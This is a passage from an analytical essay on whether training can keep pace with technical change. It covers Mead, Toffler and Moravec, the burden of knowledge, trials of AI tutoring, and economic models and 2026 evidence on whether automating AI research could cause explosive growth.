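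Recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 6.1% in 2023 and median pay of $80,000, both among the highest of any subject, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Employers were still paying well for the degree, but more graduates were struggling to get a first job. Few American firms used AI in production that year, so most of the difficulty probably had other causes.

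Students seem to have noticed, as computing enrolment at American colleges fell in autumn 2025 after years of growth, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Newcomers similarly avoided Flash, which helped keep up the pay of those who continued to work with it. The fall in computing enrolment could likewise make graduates scarcer around 2029, if employers still want to hire them.

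## What follows if change outruns training

Studies of job advertisements, wages and syllabuses don't show training going out of date before students complete it. That could change, and premise 5 is a claim about what would happen if it did. That premise needs its own test, because a society in which degrees go out of date quickly might adapt instead of breaking down.

### Technique, working life and training

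The outcome depends on how long a set of techniques stays in use, how long a career lasts, and how long training takes. In the examples below, a career lasts 40 years and training takes four.

If techniques last longer than a working life, people can train once, and the oldest workers are usually the best teachers. Margaret Mead (1970), in *Culture and Commitment*, called such a culture "postfigurative". Its grandparents can't imagine their newborn grandchildren living any differently than they did. The earliest such societies had no written records, so any change survived only in the memories and habits of the old. This probably made change seem even slower than it was.

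If techniques last only part of a career, workers have to retrain, because what the old learned in their youth is no longer enough. In Mead's "cofigurative" culture, young and old alike learn from their contemporaries, such as classmates and fellow apprentices. Mass technical schooling belongs to this stage. Arjay Books' *Schooling in the Fourth Civilization* traces it to industry's demand for schooled workers, which grew as techniques became more sophisticated.

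If techniques go out of use faster than people can be trained in them, nobody can finish a course before its contents are obsolete. The closest of Mead's types of culture is the "prefigurative" one, in which the old learn from the young. Mead thought the world was entering such a culture, and according to Kirkus Reviews she was optimistic and felt it might be our only hope. The match is poor, though, because a student halfway through an outdated course knows no more about the new technique than the teacher does, and the best person to learn from is whoever used it most recently, whatever their age. Mead's types also overlap in practice. For example, a child can learn to speak from her parents and to program from her classmates, then show her grandfather how to use his phone.

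A simple calculation shows when workers would stop being able to keep up. Suppose that a new body of technique replaces the old one every *L* years, that retraining takes *c* years, and that workers start retraining on the day the new technique appears. They then have *L* − *c* years to use it before the next one arrives, so

share of time left for work = 1 − *c*/*L*

If nothing carries over from the old training, *c* is the full four years. If 80% carries over, *c* is 0.8 years, or a little under ten months.

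| Technique lasts | Nothing carries over | 80% carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 90% | 98% |
| 20 years | 80% | 96% |
| 10 years | 60% | 92% |
| 5 years | 20% | 84% |
| 4 years | 0% | 80% |
| 2 years | impossible | 60% |

If no training carries over to new techniques, a trade is in serious trouble before the life of its techniques falls below the length of the degree. If most of the training carries over, the trade can cope with techniques that last half as long as the degree. For people already in the trade, Premise 4 should therefore compare how long techniques last with how long retraining takes, not with the length of the original course. Even in computing, the job advertisements Deming and Noray studied suggest that replacing half of the required skills takes decades.

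Training time also limits how fast the techniques people use can change. If a method takes four years to learn and something better replaces it after three, hardly anybody works with it. Firms keep using an older method that their staff already know. Laboratories can produce methods faster than people can learn them, but firms can't adopt those methods unless they are quick to learn or a machine can apply them without a trained person. Taken literally, premise 4 could hardly be true of work that people do themselves.

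### Toffler, Vinge and Moravec

The best-known warning that people would fail to keep up is Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler, an American journalist, argued that a person can absorb only so much change, and that too much in too short a time makes people ill and unable to make decisions. He relied partly on research by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored events such as a bereavement, a divorce or a new job and found that people with high totals were more likely to fall ill.

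Most of the highest scores in that research are for deaths and broken marriages, which are weak evidence about the effects of new techniques. The research also doesn't identify a rate of technical change at which a society would stop functioning. Toffler thought schools could raise the limit by teaching students how to learn and give up old ideas. The decades after his warning were a poor test of it because the American job market became less disruptive.

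Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity gives training almost no role. Vinge based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, and he thought the singularity might never come if that improvement levelled off. The closest he gets to premise 4 is a symptom he expected before the singularity. As *Deep Dive* (2023) summarizes it, automation takes over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Most people's training would then no longer qualify them for that work, but this would be a result of better machines rather than the cause of the break.

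In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec writes that evolution fitted our minds to store the skills and memories of a stone-age life, not the complexity of the last ten thousand years. People have kept up "after a fashion" by dividing labour, using memory aids such as poetry and schooling, keeping written records and, recently, building machines that do some of the thinking. Moravec writes that more and more essential activity has moved outside human bodies and minds, and that intelligent machines "may complete the trend".

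Moravec returned to this idea in a 1995 Wired interview, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, where he compared modern workers to animals trained to do circus tricks. In a caption in *Robot* (1998), he wrote that modern life has evolved "much too fast for our biology to have kept up", and that many people manage to fit into it but some never do.

The claim that technical education is obsolete before students complete it doesn't appear in *The Universal Robot* or in two later essays that cover much the same ground. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) writes that people are limited by "the slow pace of human learning" compared with that of machines, and he repeats the phrase in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994). His concern about education is that it may become unnecessary. Once factories run themselves, he writes in the 1993 essay, poor countries will be able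 to attract industry without a trained population. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he also imagined robot tutors teaching people in order to bring them into the world community, since they wouldn't need an education for jobs.

Moravec's history in some ways counts against premise 5. If he is right, social change outran human biology thousands of years ago, and people responded by inventing schools and writing. Being outrun did not by itself cause a breakdown. The outcome could be different with machines only if they carried on without us, which schools and books could not do.

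### Whether machines would take over

If training becomes obsolete, people may fail to keep up and machines may take their place. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described how this might happen in space. Communities with more machines per person would expand faster, and because people physically cannot keep up with self-improving machines, the ratio of people to machines would fall towards zero.

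Whether machines replace workers depends on how capable and cheap the machines are, and hardly at all on how long the workers' training stays current. Power looms replaced handloom weavers even though weaving techniques had changed slowly for centuries, so a skill can be up to date when a machine takes it over. A skill that changes every year is still safe from automation as long as no machine can do the work.

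Short-lived training gives employers an extra reason to automate. If retraining a worker costs $30,000, it adds $3,000 a year to the cost of employing that person if the training lasts ten years, and $15,000 a year if it lasts two. A firm can update a thousand identical machines by copying one program, so faster change favours machines. But the annual cost of retraining rises gradually as training gets shorter-lived, without jumping when its useful life drops below the length of a degree.

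Moravec also pushed back his dates for capable machines. In 1978 he assumed that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in about ten years. By 1991 he expected the hardware alone to take up to fifty years. He also expected then that a mass-produced universal robot would arrive in about a decade, and it did not arrive on time either. These missed predictions don't refute his account of what such machines would do, but they are a reason not to treat obsolete degrees as a sign that the machines are about to arrive.

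### Why fast change may slow itself down

The people who produce new techniques need training too, which creates a feedback loop:

1. Trained people invent new techniques.
2. The new techniques make part of their own training obsolete.
3. They spend more time retraining and less time inventing.
4. New techniques arrive more slowly.
5. Training lasts longer, and the inventors get some of their time back.

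Suppose that innovators replace their body of technique *v* times a year, and that each replacement costs them *c* years of retraining. Retraining then takes up a share *cv* of their time. If they would replace it *v*₀ times a year with no retraining to do, the actual pace is

*v* = *v*₀(1 − *cv*)

which rearranges to

1/*v* = 1/*v*₀ + *c*

The left side is how long a technique lasts, which equals the time it would last if nobody had to retrain, plus the retraining time. If a technique would otherwise last six years and retraining takes four, it lasts ten. Doubling the inventors' speed cuts the six years to three, but the technique still lasts seven. However fast they work, it never lasts less than four years. In this model, change slows as it approaches the speed at which innovators could no longer keep up, so they never reach the situation in premise 4.

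The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the people who cause the change are also the ones who have to adapt to it. A small group can set the pace for a much larger one. Apple's engineers didn't have to learn a new trade when their company rejected Flash, but many Flash developers did. The loop therefore protects a field better from its own inventions than from those of outsiders. It would also offer little protection if machines did the inventing and could copy new skills to one another, since *c* would then be close to zero.

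### The burden of knowledge

Retraining slows innovators when old knowledge becomes useless. If old knowledge stays useful, newcomers instead have more to learn before they can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Innovators can respond by studying longer or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams, and either response reduces what one person can achieve alone.

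Jones (2009) tested the idea on American patent records in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Inventors' age at their first patented invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade, average team size grew by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. In fields that require more knowledge, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. Jones argues that this is because people entering such a field learn a narrower part of it instead of studying for longer.

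*Age and Great Invention* (2010) found a larger delay among Nobel laureates and other noted inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at its beginning, and they didn't make up for it by being more productive later in life.

Each trend has other possible causes. Young scientists may wait longer for their own laboratory because senior people hold the posts, and teams may have grown because equipment became more expensive and long-distance communication cheaper. Separate causes like these are less able to explain all of the trends together. The burden of knowledge also fits the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

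The burden of knowledge is in tension with premise 4. If a field with 100 topics adds ten new ones every year and ten old ones become useless, students always have 100 to learn, and the course never needs to get longer. If only two become useless each year, students have 180 topics to learn after ten years. Training therefore gets longer because most old knowledge keeps its value, so ever-longer training is evidence against the claim that education is becoming obsolete.

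When a field discards much of its old knowledge, newcomers can contribute sooner because they need less of it, as happened in physics in the 1920s. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. In physics, the share who had done it by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, when quantum mechanics was taking shape. Here the break in knowledge came first and made it easier to catch up, whereas in premise 5 the break comes after people fail to catch up.

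Specialisation makes coordination harder. If a project needs twice as much knowledge and each person can learn no more than before, a team of five has to become a team of ten. The number of pairs who may need to understand each other then rises from 10 to 45. This slows research, but the slowdown is gradual, organisations can reduce it with better management, and it doesn't suggest a sudden break.

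### A trade with new tools every year

Schools and employers can also change what they teach and when. Consider a hypothetical trade, perhaps a kind of surveying, whose principles never change but whose instruments and software are all replaced every January. Students spend three years on the principles and one on the tools. A student who learned the tools in the first year would see them replaced three times before graduation. This trade satisfies the popular version of premise 4 as fully as any trade could.

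The remedy is to teach the tools last or let employers teach them. Suppose someone who knows the principles needs three weeks to learn each year's tools. That is about 6% of the working year, or 120 weeks over a 40-year career, as much study as Thomas Jones counted in an entire engineering degree. This is a substantial amount of time, and a school that refused to change its timetable would serve its students badly. But surveyors would still put buildings in the right places, and experienced surveyors would still be better than beginners at noticing when a measurement made no sense.

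If the principles also changed every January, every surveyor would be a beginner each year, and the trade could hardly exist. Premise 5 holds only if something like this is happening in many trades at once, and a list of obsolete software can't show that it is.

Real trades fall between the two cases, and people can reuse more than formal principles. The essay *Ripples and Puddles* suggests that even bookkeeping and calculus depend on much older abilities, since we learn to multiply or integrate the way our ancestors learned the procedures of village life. Those abilities don't become obsolete when the software changes. How quickly people can apply them to a new tool depends partly on how they are taught, which is one reason AI might change the balance.

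### Trials of learning with AI

If AI helped people learn faster, it would shorten training, which would make premise 4 harder to satisfy. If people used it to avoid learning, they might keep up with their work while understanding less of it. Randomised trials have found examples of both.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared the two methods in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. The students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. Their median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time. The researchers had carefully designed the tutor to use worked solutions and take students through one step at a time, so the result doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. The tests also came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students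 remembered later.

In a trial at a Turkish high school, the design of an AI tool affected how much students learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand students a plain chatbot, an AI tutor that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. Compared with the group without AI, practice scores were 48% higher in the chatbot group and 127% higher in the tutor group. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as that group, despite its higher practice scores.

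*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, is the trial closest to the surveyors' problem because its participants had to learn an unfamiliar tool. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a new software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Shen and Tamkin did the work for Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

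Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who only had it write the code. The sample is too small to establish why, and the more curious programmers may have learned more with any method. The quiz also tested knowledge that programmers might seldom need if they always have an assistant, though someone still has to notice the assistant's mistakes. If a trade's tools change every year, programmers who let the assistant do the work could deliver every project on time and still know little about that year's tools when the year ends.

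## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If machines did the inventing, the time people need for training would no longer limit how fast new techniques appear. This is the strongest modern form of premise 5, because it rests on a mechanism rather than an extrapolated curve. Before the demographic transition, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Richer families no longer have more children, but a richer economy can still build more computers. If computers could do research, more output would again mean more researchers, and growth could resume accelerating.

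Tom Davidson set out a version of this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he saw a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. At that growth rate, output would double every 2.6 years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth and put the odds of it happening by the end of the century at about even. They define it as growth about ten times faster than is typical of the most advanced economies. Both estimates depend on economic models that nobody has tested at such rates, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge.

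### From more people to more machines

In 1995 Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation for new ideas that many later models use. If *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and *c* a constant, then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

The exponent *λ* is normally at most 1, since twice as many people working at once partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent *φ* measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if each idea makes the next one easier to find, and negative if the easy discoveries run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

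growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, with *β* = 1 − *φ*

This is the equation that Bloom and colleagues used to measure research productivity, with *λ* set to 1.

Suppose that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n* and technology at a steady rate *g*. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so *λn* = *βg*, and

*g* = *λn*/*β*

Given Bloom and colleagues' whole-economy *β* of 3.4, technology would grow by about 0.24% a year in the long run if the number of researchers grew only as fast as world population does now, 0.83% a year.

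Now suppose that machines do the research, and that the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to *A*. This could happen if *A* measured the efficiency of AI programs, because a program that needs half the computing power can run in twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing *L* with a multiple of *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(*λ* + *φ*)

Growth is hyperbolic, and so explosive, if the exponent *λ* + *φ* is above 1, which is the same as *λ* > *β*. The whole-economy figures of *λ* = 1 and *φ* = −2.4 give an exponent of −1.4, so each doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by a factor of about five. With a fixed number of human researchers, the factor would be about ten. Automating research would therefore not be enough for explosive growth across the whole economy if ideas stayed as hard to find as they have been.

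### When machines do the other work too

The outcome changes if machines can also do the rest of the economy's work. Output can then pay for more machines, and some of those machines can do research. Suppose that output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*κ*

where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, and output rises by *κ*% when that stock rises by 1%. The remaining share, 1 − *κ*, belongs to inputs that the economy can't build more of. These include land and also people, as long as machines can't replace them.

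For growth to stay steady, capital and output have to grow equally fast. Capital growth of 1% raises output by only *κ*%, so technology has to supply the other (1 − *κ*)%. If research effort also grows by 1%, it can sustain technology growth of *λ*/*β*%. Growth speeds up when research supplies more than the economy needs to stay steady, which happens if

*κ* + *λ*/*β* > 1

The table uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate, for which *λ*/*β* is 0.29. It assumes that people now account for 60% of production, capital for 35% and land for 5%, and that machines do all the research.

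| What machines can do besides research | *κ* | *κ* + *λ*/*β* | Explosive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than now | 0.35 | 0.64 | No |
| Half of the work people do | 0.65 | 0.94 | No |
| All of the work people do | 0.95 | 1.24 | Yes |

On these assumptions, the tipping point comes when machines can do about 60% of the work that people do now. Growth can explode even if ideas are very hard to find, because the economy makes up for each researcher's low output by building ever more machine researchers.

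Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition of this kind for an economy with several research fields. In their model, automation can offset diminishing returns through two loops: progress in each field raises productivity in the others, and higher output pays for more research.

Even an economy that meets the condition need not change abruptly. Suppose machines can do everything and no fixed input matters, so *κ* = 1, and suppose capital is worth three years of output and the economy invests a quarter of its output every year. Capital then grows by about 8% a year and output by about 10%. With the same *λ* and *β*, growth takes about 35 years to reach 30%, and the formula reaches infinity after about 53 years. Wear and tear would delay both dates, while factories that quickly built copies of themselves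 would bring them forward. In this example, the switch from human to machine work raises growth from about 3% to 10%, and could be more abrupt than the acceleration that follows.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a faster case, in which a century of progress fits into a decade. If that progress equalled a century of growth at 2% a year, growth during the decade would be about 22% a year. Like Davidson and his co-authors, they distinguish a feedback loop through technology from one through industry. The distinction affects timing because a new program can run on existing computers within hours, while a new factory can take years to build.

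### AI research on AI

That difference in speed is why recent work concentrates on AI research itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automating this research could radically accelerate AI progress without any new hardware. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

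They apply Jones's equation to the quality of AI software and take the ratio *λ*/*β* from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates of this ratio for three branches of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, compared with 0.29 for the whole economy, so software would meet the condition without a contribution from capital. On average, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress at the end is more than ten times as fast as now.

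Acceleration would fade if the ratio were below 1, and in two of the three branches the 90% range extends that low, to 0.73 and 0.38. The average *λ* is also suspiciously high, because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. The ratio is easier to estimate than either number alone, and keeping it fixed while setting *λ* to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23. A larger problem is that AI software improved while computing power was growing very fast, and some improvements only help on larger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that this probably makes the estimated ratio too high.

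The model also requires some implausibly quick steps. The ninth doubling takes about 15 days, and the formula reaches infinity less than two months later. Training one of today's best AI models can take three months or more. Developers can improve an AI model after its main training or make training more efficient, but it isn't clear how far either could shorten the development cycle.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks that economists have neglected this cycle. He calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". If each new system takes three months to build, and successive systems are ten times, then a hundred times, then a thousand times better than the one before, progress is very fast. But after any number of years only a finite number of systems exist, so capability is still finite. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation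 time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also gives an example of a Type I explosion, in which capability never reaches infinity. If the speed of improvement is *A* × log *A* instead of a power of *A*, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction and assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all of that capacity for research.

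*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to counting researchers in this way. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because many important ideas would never occur to a weaker researcher. But the objection doesn't favour either side, since it means that millions of mediocre machine researchers might achieve little, and also that a modest gain in ability could matter more than a huge gain in numbers.

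### Experiments and other things that stay slow

Twenty million machine researchers would also have to share the computers used for AI experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If 5,000 people use that capacity now, each of the 20 million would have 1/4,000 as much computing. They could choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or find improvements that need none. Whether this would be enough depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

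*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how hardware could hold back software. In it, a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of the compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The paper cites evidence that past improvements in algorithms did depend on scale, though not to this extreme.

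Aghion, Jones and Jones make a more general objection. If an economy needs many different tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks that improve slowly determine how fast it can grow. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same idea to AI research. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each take half of the computing cost. If AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was, and further gains on that step save almost nothing. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls until AI can help with the other step too.

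For the wider economy, the objection undermines the table above, which assumes that land keeps its 5% share for ever. If machines and land are poor substitutes, land becomes more valuable as machines multiply. Suppose that machines produce 95% of output at first and that, when the economy has *m* times as many of them,

output = 1 / (0.95/*m* + 0.05)

With eight times as many machines, output is about six times higher, and the share that depends on land has risen from 5% to about 30%. The larger land share is just enough to bring *κ* + *λ*/*β* back below 1, so the acceleration ends. With a hundred times as many machines, output is 17 times higher, and it can never exceed 20 times its starting level without better technology.

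The reply is that a limit may take effect only after output has grown a great deal. A sixfold rise in output within a few decades would be the largest economic change in history. Davidson and his co-authors also found that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu object that critics who appeal to physical limits or fixed inputs rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. The land example is one such calculation, but its result is sensitive to how easily machines could make up for whatever stays scarce, which nobody has measured for an automated economy.

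Energy and politics could slow the loop well before land does. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from the *Economist* showing that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over the last three years total $85 billion. Companies could also run out of money if revenue grows more slowly than the cost of computing power. One reply is that companies and countries in a race will build wherever they can. Yet Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion very seriously, want governments to be able to limit its pace, for instance by restricting how much capabilities may increase in a given time. Premise 5 would then depend partly on government decisions, which growth equations can't predict.

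### Testing the loop with data from 2026

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding itself up. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough people and machines work on it. Each year, staff numbers at the leading companies have been doubling or tripling, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a speed-up that would continue even if these outside inputs stopped growing.

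Their test follows the effect of an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. At each step, they estimate the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in the one before. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

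They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. They estimate the last term at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

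The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained about 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Even fourfold is probably too high, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% a point.

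This result is weaker than it looks. An average over 16 points doesn't show whether growth rose within the period. If the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought the total to four times, each of the last six added about 18%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, that lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which is below the 9% average. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. On this evidence, AI has probably not reached the threshold yet, but there is no reliable measure of how far away it is.

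The Epoch index gives a simpler test, because a strong loop should make its scores rise faster and faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. An Epoch update from September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace nearly doubled once and has been about steady since, which looks more like a jump to a new rate than a hyperbola. Even a steady 14 points a year requires computing power and algorithmic efficiency, combined, to grow about ninefold each year, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

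METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The speed-up is clearer here, but METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring.

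Extrapolations of the length of tasks AI can complete depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a doubling every seven months would lead to tasks that take a person about six weeks of working time by mid-2028. A doubling every four months would lead to about ten months, and a doubling every three months to about four years. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations in which AI can automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date would be much too early if the trend slowed modestly, and the tests that could reveal a slowdown have become unreliable.

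Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure, so outsiders can't easily check it. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This isn't surprising, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

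OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers find AI tools valuable. A company chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median researcher's AI usage rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. But this spending also means that research inputs are growing faster, so part of any recent speed-up may come from spending more on computers, as it has for years.

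AI has been less impressive at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Volunteers have worked on this for years, and 82 publicly recorded improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a version from March 2026, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. The AI agents made only small contributions, perhaps partly because so many people had already worked on the program. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and in those terms the volunteers had already picked the apples that were easiest to reach.

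Clark is more confident. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimates at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration by 2029 in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. These estimates don't directly conflict, because full automation and acceleration are different events. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

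### AI in the output figures

Premise 5 is about society, so AI has to affect more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress will most likely come first in "narrow" capabilities, such as mathematics and software, where a machine can quickly check whether an answer is right. In medicine or construction, checking may take months. AI could therefore get better at improving itself very quickly while most of the economy grew much as before. Computer chips are a partial precedent, since they kept improving quickly while American productivity growth slowed.

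So far, AI has had little visible effect on total output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three, or less than 0.3% a year. If output grew by 30% a year, it would more than double in that time. Executives may be wrong about the future, and output figures leave out much of the benefit to people who use chatbots for free. But statisticians would find it hard to miss annual growth a hundred times the gain these executives expect from AI.

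The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs that machines were taking over production. If they were, capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%, and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded in 2021 that an economic singularity was not near. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the tests need repeating with new data. They may also give little warning. In the earlier table, the economy is still just short of the threshold for self-reinforcing growth when machines can do all the research and half of everything else.

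The revenue of AI companies, which has grown about threefold a year according to Epoch AI data, offers a more immediate test. If AI made up 1% of an economy and kept tripling while everything else grew by 2% a year, total growth would be 4% in the first year, 8% in the second, 18% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Starting from 0.1% would delay this by only about two years. Revenue therefore can't keep tripling for long unless total output grows much faster or customers pay for AI by spending less on other things. If world growth is still about 3% when AI revenue reaches a tenth of the economy, customers will have diverted most of that money from programmers, call centres and other services.
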